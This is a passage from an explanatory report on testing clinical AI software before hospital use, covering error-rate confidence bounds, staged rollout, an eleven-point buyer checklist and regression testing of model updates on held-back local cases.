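After 100 patients without a harmful error, the upper end of the 95% confidence range for the error rate is still about 3%, and after 500 it is about 0.6%. Such rates may be acceptable for acne creams but would be far too high for a drug such as warfarin, where an error can be fatal, so riskier uses need longer testing stages.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every harmful error, but the Kenyan records show that they miss some. A second doctor could independently review some of the same cases to measure how often this happens. Whether the software moves to the next stage should depend on the errors found as well as the number of patients, and a serious error should move it back a stage.

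### Evidence to demand before use

The amount of evidence required should increase with the possible harm. For discharge summaries that a doctor will check, a blinded comparison followed by a supervised pilot may be enough. Software that influences treatment or advises patients directly should normally be tested in a randomised trial.

Some of the best questions for a buyer are old. After the reports about Watson for Oncology, Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* recommended asking about similar patients elsewhere, tests on the hospital's own data, monitoring and a fallback plan. The following checklist adds to those questions. A hospital should ask for:

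1. A specific outcome that the software should improve, such as missed drug interactions, and the hospital's current figure for it. Without that figure, nobody can tell later whether the software helped.
2. Results from similar patients in a similar setting. Treatments that are standard in New York may be unavailable or unaffordable elsewhere.
3. A test on the hospital's own records, with their abbreviations, copied text and missing results, and not on summaries that someone has tidied up.
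4. A blinded comparison with current care, in which reviewers can reject both options. They should rate how serious each error is and look for important advice that is missing.
5. A test with the people who will use the software, compared with similar people using their normal sources. It should report how often users followed good advice and how often they rejected bad advice.
6. A randomised trial if the software will influence treatment, with enough patients to detect a worthwhile benefit. The report should include the range of uncertainty and say which harms the trial was too small to detect.
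7. The cost of the tests, referrals and treatments that the software recommends, as well as its price.
8. A comparison with the graph removed, if the developer claims that a medical knowledge graph makes the advice better or safer.
9. The names of those who paid for and ran each study, and all the results, including unfavourable ones. At least one study should be independent of the developer.
10. A plan for supervision and monitoring that names who can switch the software off and how staff will work without it.
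11. Repeated tests after every change to the language model, its instructions, the linking tool or the UMLS release.

To check updates to an AI system, the hospital can keep a fixed set of its own cases that the developer never sees. The set should include rare but dangerous situations, such as a drug allergy or a pregnant patient with high blood pressure. After each update, staff run the old and new versions on these cases and review every answer that changed, even if the average score stayed the same.

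A company may change its language model between UMLS releases, so the contract should require notice of every change and let the hospital keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one. If an update changes the advice in a dangerous case, doctors should go back to approving every recommendation before it reaches a patient.
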